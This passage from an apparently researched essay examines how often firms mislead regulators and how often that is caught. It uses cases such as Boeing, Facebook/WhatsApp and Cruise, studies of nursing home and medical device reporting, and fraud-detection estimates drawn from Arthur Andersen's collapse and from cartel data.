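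- In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, partly over how the parties would choose an independent monitor.
- In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement, which doesn't require a judge's approval. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including a second fine of $243.6 million. As Fortune (2025) reported, it could choose its own compliance consultant and would have no independent monitor.
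- In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge. He thought that the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability", according to Insurance Journal (2026), but that he had no authority to stop it.
- In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights under the federal crime victims law.

The families then asked the full appeals court to review that decision, arguing that it lets corporate defendants exploit a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

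### Facebook and WhatsApp

The European Commission reviews large mergers before they go ahead, and the companies must give it correct information that isn't misleading. When Facebook bought WhatsApp, the hazard was to competition rather than safety. If Facebook could link WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts, it could combine what it knew about people who used both services.

Facebook notified the European Commission of its plan to buy WhatsApp in August 2014. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could reliably match the two sets of accounts automatically, and Facebook said it could not, according to Pfeifle's *EU Commission fines Facebook 110M euros*. Facebook said this in both the notification form and its reply to a request for information. The Commission approved the merger that October.

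Facebook exposed the problem itself in August 2016, when WhatsApp announced new terms of service that let it link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission brought charges that December. It found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014, and that Facebook staff had known this and known it was relevant to the review. The Commission has not publicly identified who drafted the answers, or shown that the drafters were the people who knew. It didn't have to, because the rules cover negligence as well as intent, and it concluded that Facebook had been at least negligent.

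Facebook cooperated and accepted that it had broken the rules, but said that the errors were unintentional and had not changed the outcome. The Commission agreed that the outcome was unaffected, because in 2014 it had also considered what would happen if matching were possible and had still found no serious competition problem.

In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information about its WhatsApp takeover, and called the fine proportionate and deterrent (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). The legal maximum was 1% of turnover (BetaNews, *Facebook hit with massive fine for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). The fine was about 0.4% of Facebook's 2016 revenue and 0.6% of the $19 billion price announced for WhatsApp. It is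 hard to call that a strong deterrent for a buyer who thought an honest answer might block the deal.

### Cruise's robotaxi crash

Cruise was General Motors' self-driving car company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required Cruise and other operators of automated cars to report a serious crash within a day of learning of it and to update the report ten days later. The case closely parallels AI developers' incident disclosures because software was driving and the company held the recordings.

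On 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff briefed federal, state and city officials the next day. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders and lawyers, knew about the dragging before those meetings, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. Staff had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging. Internet problems disrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

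The omission came to light when Cruise employees later gave NHTSA footage that showed the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the department the complete video on 3 October. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

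Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. These accounts are hard to reconcile. A company may admit to intent because a settlement is cheaper than a trial, so the admission is weak evidence of what any one employee was thinking. But the people responsible for the report almost certainly had access to a fact that 100 of their colleagues knew.

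Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Officials credited it for its prompt internal investigation and cooperation (Courthouse News, *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*). NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024)), and California's utilities commission added $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). The commercial damage was far greater. Cruise lost its leadership and about a quarter of its workforce (Fortune, 2024), and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

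### Concealment and ignorance inside the firm

Prosecutors tried one person over these four omissions, and the jury acquitted him. One reason is that in large firms, the people who know about a hazard are often not the people who report to the regulator. Boeing's engineers understood MCAS, while its technical pilots described it to the training officials. At DuPont, plant staff collected the samples, and a lawyer explained years later why the company had not reported them. A criminal conviction generally requires proof that a particular person knew a statement was false, and the person who made the statement can plausibly say that nobody told them. Section 8(e) and the European merger rules avoid much of this difficulty because the regulator doesn't have to find one guilty individual.

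It is often impossible to establish what someone knew when they first wrote to a regulator, but it can be easier to establish when they found out and whether they then corrected the record. On the facts Boeing admitted, its pilots did not know about the change at first, but concealed it from the FAA after they learned of it. DuPont's lawyers had the cord-blood result for over five months before Bilott sent it in. Facebook's case is the least clear of the four, because the public findings show that some staff knew about matching but not whether the people who wrote the answers did.

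Each delay below starts when the firm had the information and should have disclosed it, and ends when the regulator learned of it. For Cruise, the delay ends when California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it received the full video.

| Firm | What it left out | Delay | Source of discovery | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | PFOA in umbilical cord blood | Nearly 20 years | Opposing lawyer in a lawsuit | $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million in projects |
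| Boeing | MCAS could act at low speed | About 2 years | Fatal crash | $487 million in fines, within packages worth about $3.6 billion |
| Facebook | Automatic account matching was possible | 2 years | WhatsApp's new terms of service | €110 million |
| Cruise | Car dragged the pedestrian | About 10 days | Another agency, then the full video | $2.1 million in fines |

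## How often is a report wrong when someone checks it?

To estimate what share of all reports is misleading, someone has to compare a whole set of them, not just exposed cases like Volkswagen's and DuPont's, with evidence that the firms didn't produce. Few people have done this. The best comparisons cover American nursing homes, which leave out more than 40% of the serious falls they should report, and medical device makers, which file at least 14% of their accident reports late. Elsewhere the checks are weaker, and hardly any can distinguish deceit from carelessness.

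### Comparing reports with a second record

American nursing homes that take public money must fill in a standard form about each resident at regular intervals, and again when a resident leaves for hospital. The form records whether the resident has fallen and how bad any injuries were. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates the homes, uses this information to calculate each home's fall rate, which it publishes and counts towards the home's star rating. A home that reports a broken hip therefore looks worse. But the hospital that treats the hip bills Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and has no reason to protect the nursing home.

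*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) matched the forms to the bills and found that homes had reported 57.5% of the 150,828 serious falls between 2011 and 2015 that they should have reported. The study counted only residents who went from the home to hospital and then returned to the same home, so the staff had a clear chance to learn about the injury.

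Homes may have recorded some of the missing falls on the form as less serious than they were. The form first asks whether the resident fell at all, and the study's subgroup figures imply that homes answered yes in about 77% of these cases. So staff could have recorded nearly half of the missing serious falls as causing a minor injury or none. A nurse may not know that a hip is broken when the ambulance leaves, but homes have two weeks to complete the form and can correct it later.

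The best evidence that the homes left falls out on purpose is that they reported 94.3% of the serious falls that residents had suffered in the month before moving in, for which nobody could blame the home. Sanghavi and colleagues also offer another explanation, that admission paperwork may simply produce more accurate answers than discharge paperwork.

There is also evidence against a deliberate policy. In those years CMS published a fall rate only for long-stay residents, so a home protecting its public image had the most reason to leave out their falls. But homes left out 53% of short-stay residents' serious falls and only 37% of long-stay residents'. *Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings* provides evidence in favor of a deliberate policy, since homes reported pneumonia, which CMS doesn't publish, more fully than urinary tract infections, which it does. Taken together,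 I think the two results suggest that ratings matter but can't explain most of the gap.

The health department's inspector general repeated the comparison for the year to June 2023. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) found that homes did not report 18,369 of 42,236 such falls. This share is close to the earlier 42.5% partly by coincidence, because the mix of residents changed. Short-stay residents, whose falls homes are least likely to report, made up about a third of the first sample and 61% of the second. Among long-stay residents, the unreported share fell from 37% to 27%, so reporting on them may have improved, although the two studies define a long stay differently.

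The errors also make the published ratings misleading. Homes with published fall rates of 2% or less had left out almost two-thirds of the falls that appeared in hospital bills, while homes with rates of 5% or more had left out about a third. One large New York home reported only three of its 13 serious falls. It had a five-star rating and a published fall rate of 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%.

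Underreporting is widespread among nursing homes. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, studied 13,179 homes. Among those where long-stay residents had serious falls, about 70% reported fewer than four-fifths of the falls. Homes also left out 32% of severe pressure ulcers. States with better reporting of falls tended to have worse reporting of ulcers, which makes it hard to sort homes into honest and dishonest ones. Home health agencies did no better than nursing homes, failing to report 55% of serious falls accurately, according to a 2023 investigation that HHS OIG (2026) summarises.

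All these studies cover only injuries that led to hospital stays Medicare paid for, and hospital bills also contain errors. Nobody knows how well homes report falls that aren't treated in a hospital. The inspector general did not investigate why homes failed to report.

For medical devices, the available check is whether reports arrive on time. Manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.43 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the report arrived.

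Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time. About 13.5% were late, with 4.5% arriving after 31 to 180 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, puts the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, but more than half of those had missing or invalid dates, and about 600,000 were demonstrably late.

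Reports of deaths were late about half as often as reports of malfunctions (7% versus 14%). Three manufacturers filed more than half of all the late reports, so the typical manufacturer's rate of late reporting is lower than the overall rate.

The true rate of late reporting could be higher, because the manufacturer supplies the starting date. A company that ignores a complaint for a year and then enters last week as the starting date appears to have reported on time. The data also omit accidents that companies never report. The researchers couldn't determine why reports were late. HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* (2025) quotes them as writing that manufacturers might be withholding bad news or taking time to verify it.

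### Statistical checks

A bank's estimate of its trading risk is a forecast, so checking a single estimate against another record can't show that it was wrong. But a long run of estimates should match what happened afterwards.

Banks must hold capital, shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to their risks. Large banks calculate the risk of their own trading and report it as a value at risk, which is the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators scale that figure up to a ten-day period and multiply it by three or more to set the capital requirement, so a lower estimate immediately reduces the capital a bank must hold.

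A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should have daily losses that exceed its reported figure about 0.63 times a quarter. If the bank understates its risk by a fifth and its daily results follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the figure on about 3% of days, or twice a quarter.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks' losses exceeded their reported risk estimates an average of 0.09 times a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 times during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and 0.15 times afterwards. The average for the whole period, 0.54, looks fine because the estimates were too cautious in calm years and much too optimistic during the crisis, when they mattered most.

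A crash can ruin honest forecasts too, so the crisis figure alone doesn't show that anyone cheated. Stronger evidence is that banks underestimated their losses more often when they were short of capital, which is when they gain most from understating their risk. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter, even after Begley and colleagues allowed for the bank's usual record and for conditions affecting all banks at the time.

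A second test uses the threshold at which regulators respond to excess losses. They tolerate up to four a year, but at five they step up their scrutiny and can demand more capital. A bank with four therefore has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the following quarter as banks just below it. The banks above it may also have had somewhat worse models, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

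The banks could have done this without reporting any false numbers. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that banks with little capital choose less conservative calculation methods, which the rules allow. This freedom to choose methods also makes it nearly impossible to accuse any one bank from the statistics alone. Chance adds to the difficulty, because even a bank with perfect estimates has about a one in nine chance of five or more excess losses in a year.

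Researchers have also used statistics to check the toxic emissions that American factories report each year to the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. Factories had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls.

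De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of naturally occurring figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers beginning with the digit d is:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who guess or invent figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid suggested that factories' reports should follow it, but the reports didn't.

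Neither test shows what share of reports are false. Monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, and a factory that honestly rounds its estimates can disturb the pattern of digits. Accuracy can also change over time. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used Benford's law again in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and found that the lead figures had become more accurate. Errors can also make a factory look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, which had shown up in the EPA's emissions data, and found that it didn't exist.

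US coal mine operators had to sample the dust in their mines, because breathing it causes black lung disease. They drew air through a filter and sent the filter to the government, which weighed the dust. Officials noticed that some filters had a pale spot in the middle and concluded that someone had blown air backwards through them to remove dust. In April 1991 the Department of Labor accused more than 500 operators of tampering and issued nearly 5,000 citations.

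The operators replied that a pale spot could also form when someone dropped the filter's case or stepped on the attached hose. In 1993 a judge ruled that the spots alone did not prove tampering. He later threw out the citations against Keystone Coal, the first company to have its own trial, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1998. The wider case failed. Some operators had cheated, but the spots couldn't show which ones. Peabody Coal had pleaded guilty to tampering with samples a few months before the mass accusation.

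To see how this can happen, suppose that operators tamper with two of every 100 samples, and that tampering always leaves a pale spot on the filter. Rough handling leaves a similar spot on three of the other 98. Three of the five spotted filters then come from samples nobody tampered with, even though the test catches every case of tampering.

### Asking firms to check their own files

Regulators can also order or persuade firms to search their own records. The results are harder to interpret, because the firm whose honesty is in doubt does the checking.

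In 1991 the EPA tried to persuade companies to hand over old studies they had never submitted under section 8(e), the "substantial risk" rule from the DuPont case. When it announced a one-time Compliance Audit Program, the EPA (1991) acknowledged companies' complaints that the very high penalties discouraged them from auditing their files. A company that joined would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects on people and $6,000 for any other late study, up to a total of $1 million. Companies with large archives could ask for more time, though the EPA (1991) warned that it would look unfavourably on requests from any that had submitted nothing by November.

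More than 120 companies joined and sent in more than 10,000 studies. We can't calculate a rate from that total, because nobody knows how many studies the companies held or how many they still kept back. The total isn't a count of violations either, because companies had good reason to hand over anything doubtful. A company reached the $1 million cap after 167 ordinary studies and paid nothing for any further ones.

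Companies also disagreed with the EPA about what the law required. The agency maintained that its guidance had been sound and consistent since 1978, but in the year of the amnesty it issued a reporting guide with an index of its past decisions, so companies could look up how it had treated similar information (EPA, 1991).

Companies also confessed in large numbers under another part of the same law, which requires them to notify the EPA about certain chemical exports. After the agency toughened its penalty policy, the industry's trade association asked for a coordinated effort to settle past breaches. Companies disclosed more than 10,000 violations, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*. In both cases, the terms on offer probably influenced the number of confessions as much as the number of offences did.

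Carmakers in Japan must pass safety and emissions tests before they can mass-produce a model, and they run many of the tests themselves. After Daihatsu and other firms admitted cheating, Japan's transport ministry ordered 85 other makers of vehicles and parts to check their own certification records. In the ministry's final count (August 2024), 80 firms reported no misconduct and five reported some (Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha Motor).

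Those five firms are 6% of the total, but they include several of Japan's largest carmakers, and *Japanese Vehicle Makers Mired in Wide-Ranging Fraud Scandal* reports 38 affected models. The 6% also excludes Daihatsu and the other firms whose cheating had prompted the order.

Some of the misconduct was clearly deliberate. According to the ministry (July 2024), Toyota submitted false data from pedestrian safety tests and improperly altered cars for crash tests. In its account, republished in Automotive World's *Report on investigation of facts regarding the existence of irregularities in applications*, Suzuki assumes that a tester rewrote braking distances because there was no time to repeat the test. Vehicles with false test data were not necessarily unsafe. The ministry (June 2024) checked three Mazda and Yamaha models still in production and then allowed the companies to resume shipments.

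The ministry sent inspectors to the firms that had confessed, and they found nothing new at Mazda, Yamaha, Honda or Suzuki. Toyota had told the ministry in early July that its review had found problems in seven models and no others, but the inspectors found irregularities in seven more. The ministry issued a correction order, and Toyota apologised and attributed the irregularities to failings on the shop floor and in management. Toyota's own review had missed half of the affected models, so the 80 clean reports deserve some scepticism.

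### Why the figures don't average into one rate

| What firms reported | Yardstick | Share wrong or late | Was intent shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes' serious falls, 2011–2015 (Sanghavi and colleagues) | Hospital bills | 42.5% missing | No |
| Nursing homes' serious falls, 2022–2023 (HHS OIG) | Hospital bills | 43% missing | No |
| Nursing homes' severe pressure ulcers (Sanghavi and Chen) | Hospital bills | 32% missing | No |
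| Home care agencies' serious falls (HHS OIG) | Hospital bills | 55% not accurately reported | No |
| Medical device accidents and malfunctions (Everhart and colleagues) | Date the FDA received the report, against the maker's own date | 13.5% late, 15.5% with unusable dates | No |
| Banks' trading risk (Begley and colleagues) | Later trading losses | No share; 2.4 times the expected number of excess losses in 2007–2009 | Pattern suggests it, but not for any one bank |
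| Factories' toxic air emissions (de Marchi and Hamilton) | Pollution monitors and first digits | No share | No |
| Chemical risk studies, 1991 amnesty | Companies' own files | Unknown; more than 10,000 late studies | No |
| Vehicle certification tests (Japan's transport ministry) | Firms' own records, then inspections of those that confessed | 5 of 85 firms | Yes, in some cases |
| Coal dust samples, 1991 | Pale spots on filters | None established | No, and the main case failed |

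The figures of 43%, 14% and 6% can't be meaningfully averaged, because the first is a share of events, the second a share of reports and the third a share of firms. If 100 firms each file 100 reports and five of the firms falsify one report each, 5% of firms have misled the regulator but only 0.05% of reports are false. The share of firms that cheat also tends to be higher over longer periods, because a firm counts even if it cheats only once.

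The studies also use different definitions of a wrong report. A device report filed after the 30-day deadline is late but may be accurate, while a nursing home form that omits a broken hip is false. The Japanese count includes only what firms themselves called misconduct. The well-known estimate that about 10% of large listed firms commit securities fraud each year measures something else, since the victims are investors.

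The inspector general examined falls because of long-standing doubts about nursing homes' data, and the Japanese ministry acted after a scandal, so misreporting rates in these industries are probably higher than in a typical one. But researchers can only study misreporting where a second record exists, and firms may behave worse where there isn't one.

### What makes a rate high or low

Firms seem to misreport more when the truth would hurt them more, and the best evidence comes from banks. The same bank understated its risk more when it was short of capital, so differences between honest and dishonest banks can't explain the result. The pattern is weaker in nursing homes. For-profit homes left out 45% of serious falls, compared with 39% for non-profit homes and 33% for government homes, but five-star homes left out only slightly more than one-star homes (45% against 43%).

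Carelessness and short staffing probably explain much of the rest. Homes that reported the largest share of their falls had about 9% more nursing hours per resident than those that reported the smallest. Sanghavi and colleagues also found that homes were less likely to report a Black resident's fall than a white resident's, even within the same home. Either fall would hurt the home's rating by the same amount, so a home concerned only with its rating would have no reason to treat them differently.

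Reports should be more accurate when they are easy to check, but only if someone checks them. Medicare already had the hospital bills, but nursing homes could leave out two in five falls because CMS didn't routinely compare the bills with the homes' forms. CMS now plans to add data from the bills to its fall measure. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and comparisons of firms' reports before and after automatic monitoring also suggest that checking makes reports more accurate.

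When a rule is vague, firms may leave something out because they honestly disagree about what the rule covers, not only because they want to conceal it. A chemical company has plenty of room to decide that a study doesn't meet the "substantial risk" standard for reporting, and an outsider can't easily say whether the company was wrong. Precise rules, such as a 30-day deadline, make misreporting easier to count but don't guarantee that firms will comply. Device makers missed that deadline in about one in six of the reports that had usable dates.

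## What share of misreporting is ever discovered?

The best-known estimate is that about a third of the frauds that large American companies commit against investors are discovered. Other studies of false financial accounts suggest a smaller share. None of this research measures deception of safety regulators, so it is only a proxy for that.

The nursing home studies avoided the problem because hospital bills recorded the unreported falls. Where no such record exists, researchers have had to infer the detection rate from the sudden collapse of an accounting firm, cartels that were caught twice, models of how executives weigh risks, and companies' confidential files.

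### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited roughly a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron. That autumn Enron's accounts turned out to be false. Andersen collapsed soon afterwards, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for similar fraud at Andersen's other clients. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so companies that were already cheating could not have cheated less in anticipation of it.

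Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. In each group, the share of firms caught equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the detection rate. Dividing one group by the other gives:

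share caught at other firms ÷ share caught at Andersen's clients = (fraud rate × detection rate at other firms) ÷ (fraud rate × detection rate at Andersen's clients)

Only the left side is observable, so Dyck and colleagues make two assumptions. They assume that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse, which makes the two fraud rates cancel. They also assume that the scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients, so that the detection rate there was 100%. That leaves:

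normal detection rate = share caught at other firms ÷ share caught at Andersen's former clients

The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, which would make the formula overstate the detection rate. Suppose that each group has 1,000 firms and that 100 in each are committing fraud. If scrutiny exposes all 100 at Andersen's clients and 33 are detected elsewhere, the formula correctly gives 33%. If scrutiny exposes only 60 and 20 are detected elsewhere, the formula still gives 33%, but the true detection rate is 20%. In general, the true rate is the ratio multiplied by the share of fraud that the scrutiny exposed.

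Dyck and colleagues calculated the ratio for four kinds of misconduct. The last two columns below cover 1998 to 2005. The final column shows the share of firms caught divided by 0.33, the detection rate Dyck and colleagues prefer.

| Measure | Cases in the experiment | Estimated detection rate | Firms caught, average year | Implied share of firms doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped reveal | 21 | 0.29 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
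| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 | 13.5% | 41% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 63 | 0.47 | 3.4% | 10% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 0.52 | 2.6% | 8% |

The preferred figure of 0.33 pools the first two measures and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. These measures cover what a new auditor is best placed to find, so the assumption that the auditor finds everything is most plausible for them. Shareholder lawsuits also cover matters outside the accounts. Shareholders sued Sotheby's, for example, for not telling investors that its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's, and an auditor would be unlikely to notice price-fixing.

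### How well the estimate holds up

The estimated detection rate would be too low if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, because scrutiny would have found more fraud among them than among other firms. Andersen's conviction for obstructing justice raises that possibility, but the conviction was not for bad auditing, and judges later overturned it unanimously. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight indicators of fraud for 1998–2000 and found no significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Slightly more of Andersen's clients had corrected their accounts, 16% against 14% of other firms. If that gap reflects a real difference in fraud, it would raise the second estimate from 0.34 to about 0.40.

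They also repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found that former Andersen clients and other firms were caught at statistically similar rates. If the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, the other firms should have been caught more often than former Andersen clients in those years, but they weren't.

The estimate for frauds that auditors helped reveal is unstable because it is based on just 21 cases. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises it from 0.29 to 0.59. The estimate for corrected accounts stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region Dyck and colleagues leave out.

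They describe their detection rates as upper limits, partly because Enron made people more suspicious of all companies, which would have raised detection at the other firms too. That is probably right on balance, but one bias could make normal detection look lower than it is. A nervous new auditor may insist on correcting a borderline accounting decision that the old one would have defended, which adds to the count at Andersen's former clients without any extra wrongdoing.

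The main estimate is that 10% of large listed American firms are committing securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. It combines the number of shareholder lawsuits with a detection rate derived from the two accounting measures. Using the detection rate for lawsuits instead, which is 0.47, would give an estimate of about 7%.

All of this fraud is alleged. Companies nearly always settle before a verdict, partly because executives' insurance doesn't pay out if a court convicts them. Dyck and colleagues filtered out weak cases, for example by counting only settlements of at least $3 million as serious fraud. Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, still objects that the count includes "honest mistakes and differences of opinion about accounting treatment" (quoted in Ivanova, 2023, *Fortune*). Zingales replied that only a court can document intent, and that the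 study measures misrepresentations that cost shareholders money. Grundfest's objection affects the 10% prevalence estimate more than the one-third detection rate. If a quarter of the lawsuits concerned honest mistakes, prevalence would fall by a quarter, but the detection rate would stay the same as long as honest mistakes and frauds are discovered at similar rates.

It is less clear whether safety regulators also discover a third of the deceptions aimed at them. A safety regulator can demand documents and inspect factories, which shareholders can't. But many people can make money by exposing a company that deceives investors, while hardly anyone profits from finding a false date on a drug test. False accounts also tend to come to light when the company runs out of cash, whereas a false earthquake estimate may go unchallenged for decades if there is no earthquake. These differences suggest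 that safety regulators detect a smaller share of deceptions, but no comparable experiment has tested this.

### Cartels that got caught

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Economists have tried for decades to estimate how many cartels go undetected, partly because the size of fine needed to deter a cartel depends on how likely it is to be caught. *Probability of cartel detection an application to the peruvian case* (2026) explains that the standard benchmark for a deterrent fine is the illegal profit divided by the probability of detection.

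Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated how often cartels are caught from how long known American cartels had lasted. If the authorities catch cartels quickly, few last long, so short lifespans suggest a high detection rate. Bryant and Eckard put a cartel's chance of facing federal charges at no more than 13% to 17% in any one year. This is an upper limit because their data include only cartels that the authorities eventually caught, and the ones that escaped were presumably harder to catch.

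Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the 50 fish in a second catch are marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, which would make about 500 fish in all. Ormosi applied this method to companies that the European Commission caught in cartels, and counted a company as recaptured if the Commission later caught it in another cartel.

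Companies also go out of business or stop colluding, so the model needs two quantities. One is the chance *p* that the Commission catches a colluding firm in a given year. The other is the chance *s* that a firm remains catchable from one year to the next. If both were constant, the chance that a firm caught in year 1 would escape in year 2 and be caught again in year 3 would be:

*s* × (1 − *p*) × *s* × *p*

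The model's values are those that best fit the histories of all the firms together. An earlier version of the study, *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi 2011), used 492 firms that the Commission caught between 1984 and 2005, 94 of them more than once. It put the chance of being caught below 20% in all but three years, and often below 10%. The published version extended the data to 588 firms and to 2009, and again found that the Commission discovers less than a fifth. This too is a ceiling, since firms that never get caught don't appear in the data.

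In the 2011 results, only 29% of firms remained catchable into the year after they were caught, compared with 88% in later years. The other 71% may have given up cartels, gone out of business or learned to hide better, and the model cannot separate these explanations. A regulator that sees few repeat offenders therefore can't assume that its penalties are working.

Both studies estimate the chance that a cartel is caught in a given year, although Ormosi writes in the abstract of the 2011 version that the authorities discover less than a fifth "of all cartels". A cartel that lasts six years and faces a 15% risk each year has a 62% chance of getting caught at some point. Davies and Ormosi estimate that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm in total as detected ones.

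### Separating cheating from getting caught

A company appears in the data on false accounts only if it misstated its accounts and someone noticed, so ordinary statistics are misleading. Suppose hiring a stricter auditor halves the number of companies that cheat but doubles the share of cheating companies that get caught. The number of known cases would stay the same, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that strict auditors make no difference.

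Barton, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, recommend a model with two linked equations, one for the chance that a company misstates its accounts and one for the chance that someone detects the misstatement. They applied this approach to three earlier studies of corrected accounts and showed that separating the two chances matters for interpreting those studies. The approach needs factors that plausibly affect only one of these chances, and those are hard to find.

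In *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, Zakolyukina (2018) instead modelled the decision to break GAAP, the American accounting rules. In her model, a chief executive can inflate reported profits to raise the share price, but risks a penalty if caught. She estimated the detection rate, and other quantities that can't be observed directly, by finding the values that made the model reproduce the pattern of corrected accounts at real companies between 2003 and 2010.

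The best fit was a detection rate of 2.95% a year. Over five years that comes to:

1 − (1 − 0.0295)⁵ = 13.9%

Because discovery is so unlikely, the model implies that 60% of chief executives misstate profits at least once. Most of these misstatements are small, inflating the share price by about 2% on average. The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions that executives cheat whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty and that none stay honest out of conscience.

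Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, trained statistical models on known enforcement cases to estimate how many other companies were committing similar violations. Their main model implies that in an average year 22.3% of listed American firms are misrepresenting their finances in ways that regulators could punish. The violations last 3.1 years on average, so about 7.2% of firms start one each year. Regulators eventually penalise only 3.5% of the firms that start one. That figure counts only firms that are both caught and penalised, so the share discovered could be considerably higher.

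*Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting* (Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins, 2019) studies stock option backdating, which outsiders can detect from public data. Some companies pretended to have granted options on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. This gave executives a hidden discount and overstated reported profits. Among companies with a 95% probability of having materially misstated their profits, only 11.5% later corrected their accounts. At a 99% threshold, the share was 16.1%. The press had covered backdating widely, so boards knew that their accounts might be wrong. The low correction rates despite this coverage make it harder to believe that publicity exposed every false account at Andersen's former clients, although those companies also had new auditors.

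### What companies' own files contain

Soltes's count of more than two substantiated cases per firm per week comes from three companies with about 96,000 employees each. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*, each company confirmed an average of 128 cases in 2017, of which 18 involved bribery, 16 involved accounting or reporting fraud and 94 were of other kinds, such as environmental violations. The broadest public database of violations listed an average of two per company that year. None of the three companies appeared in the records of Justice Department prosecutions, SEC enforcement or securities fraud suits.

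Three companies is a very small sample, so Soltes checked the result against data from a firm that runs misconduct hotlines for 5,779 companies. Its clients received 1.4 reports per 100 employees. That implies 1,344 reports a year at a company with 96,000 staff, of which 18.5%, or 249, would concern corporate misconduct. Companies confirmed about half of the reports they investigated, which gives about 124 cases, close to the 128 in the files.

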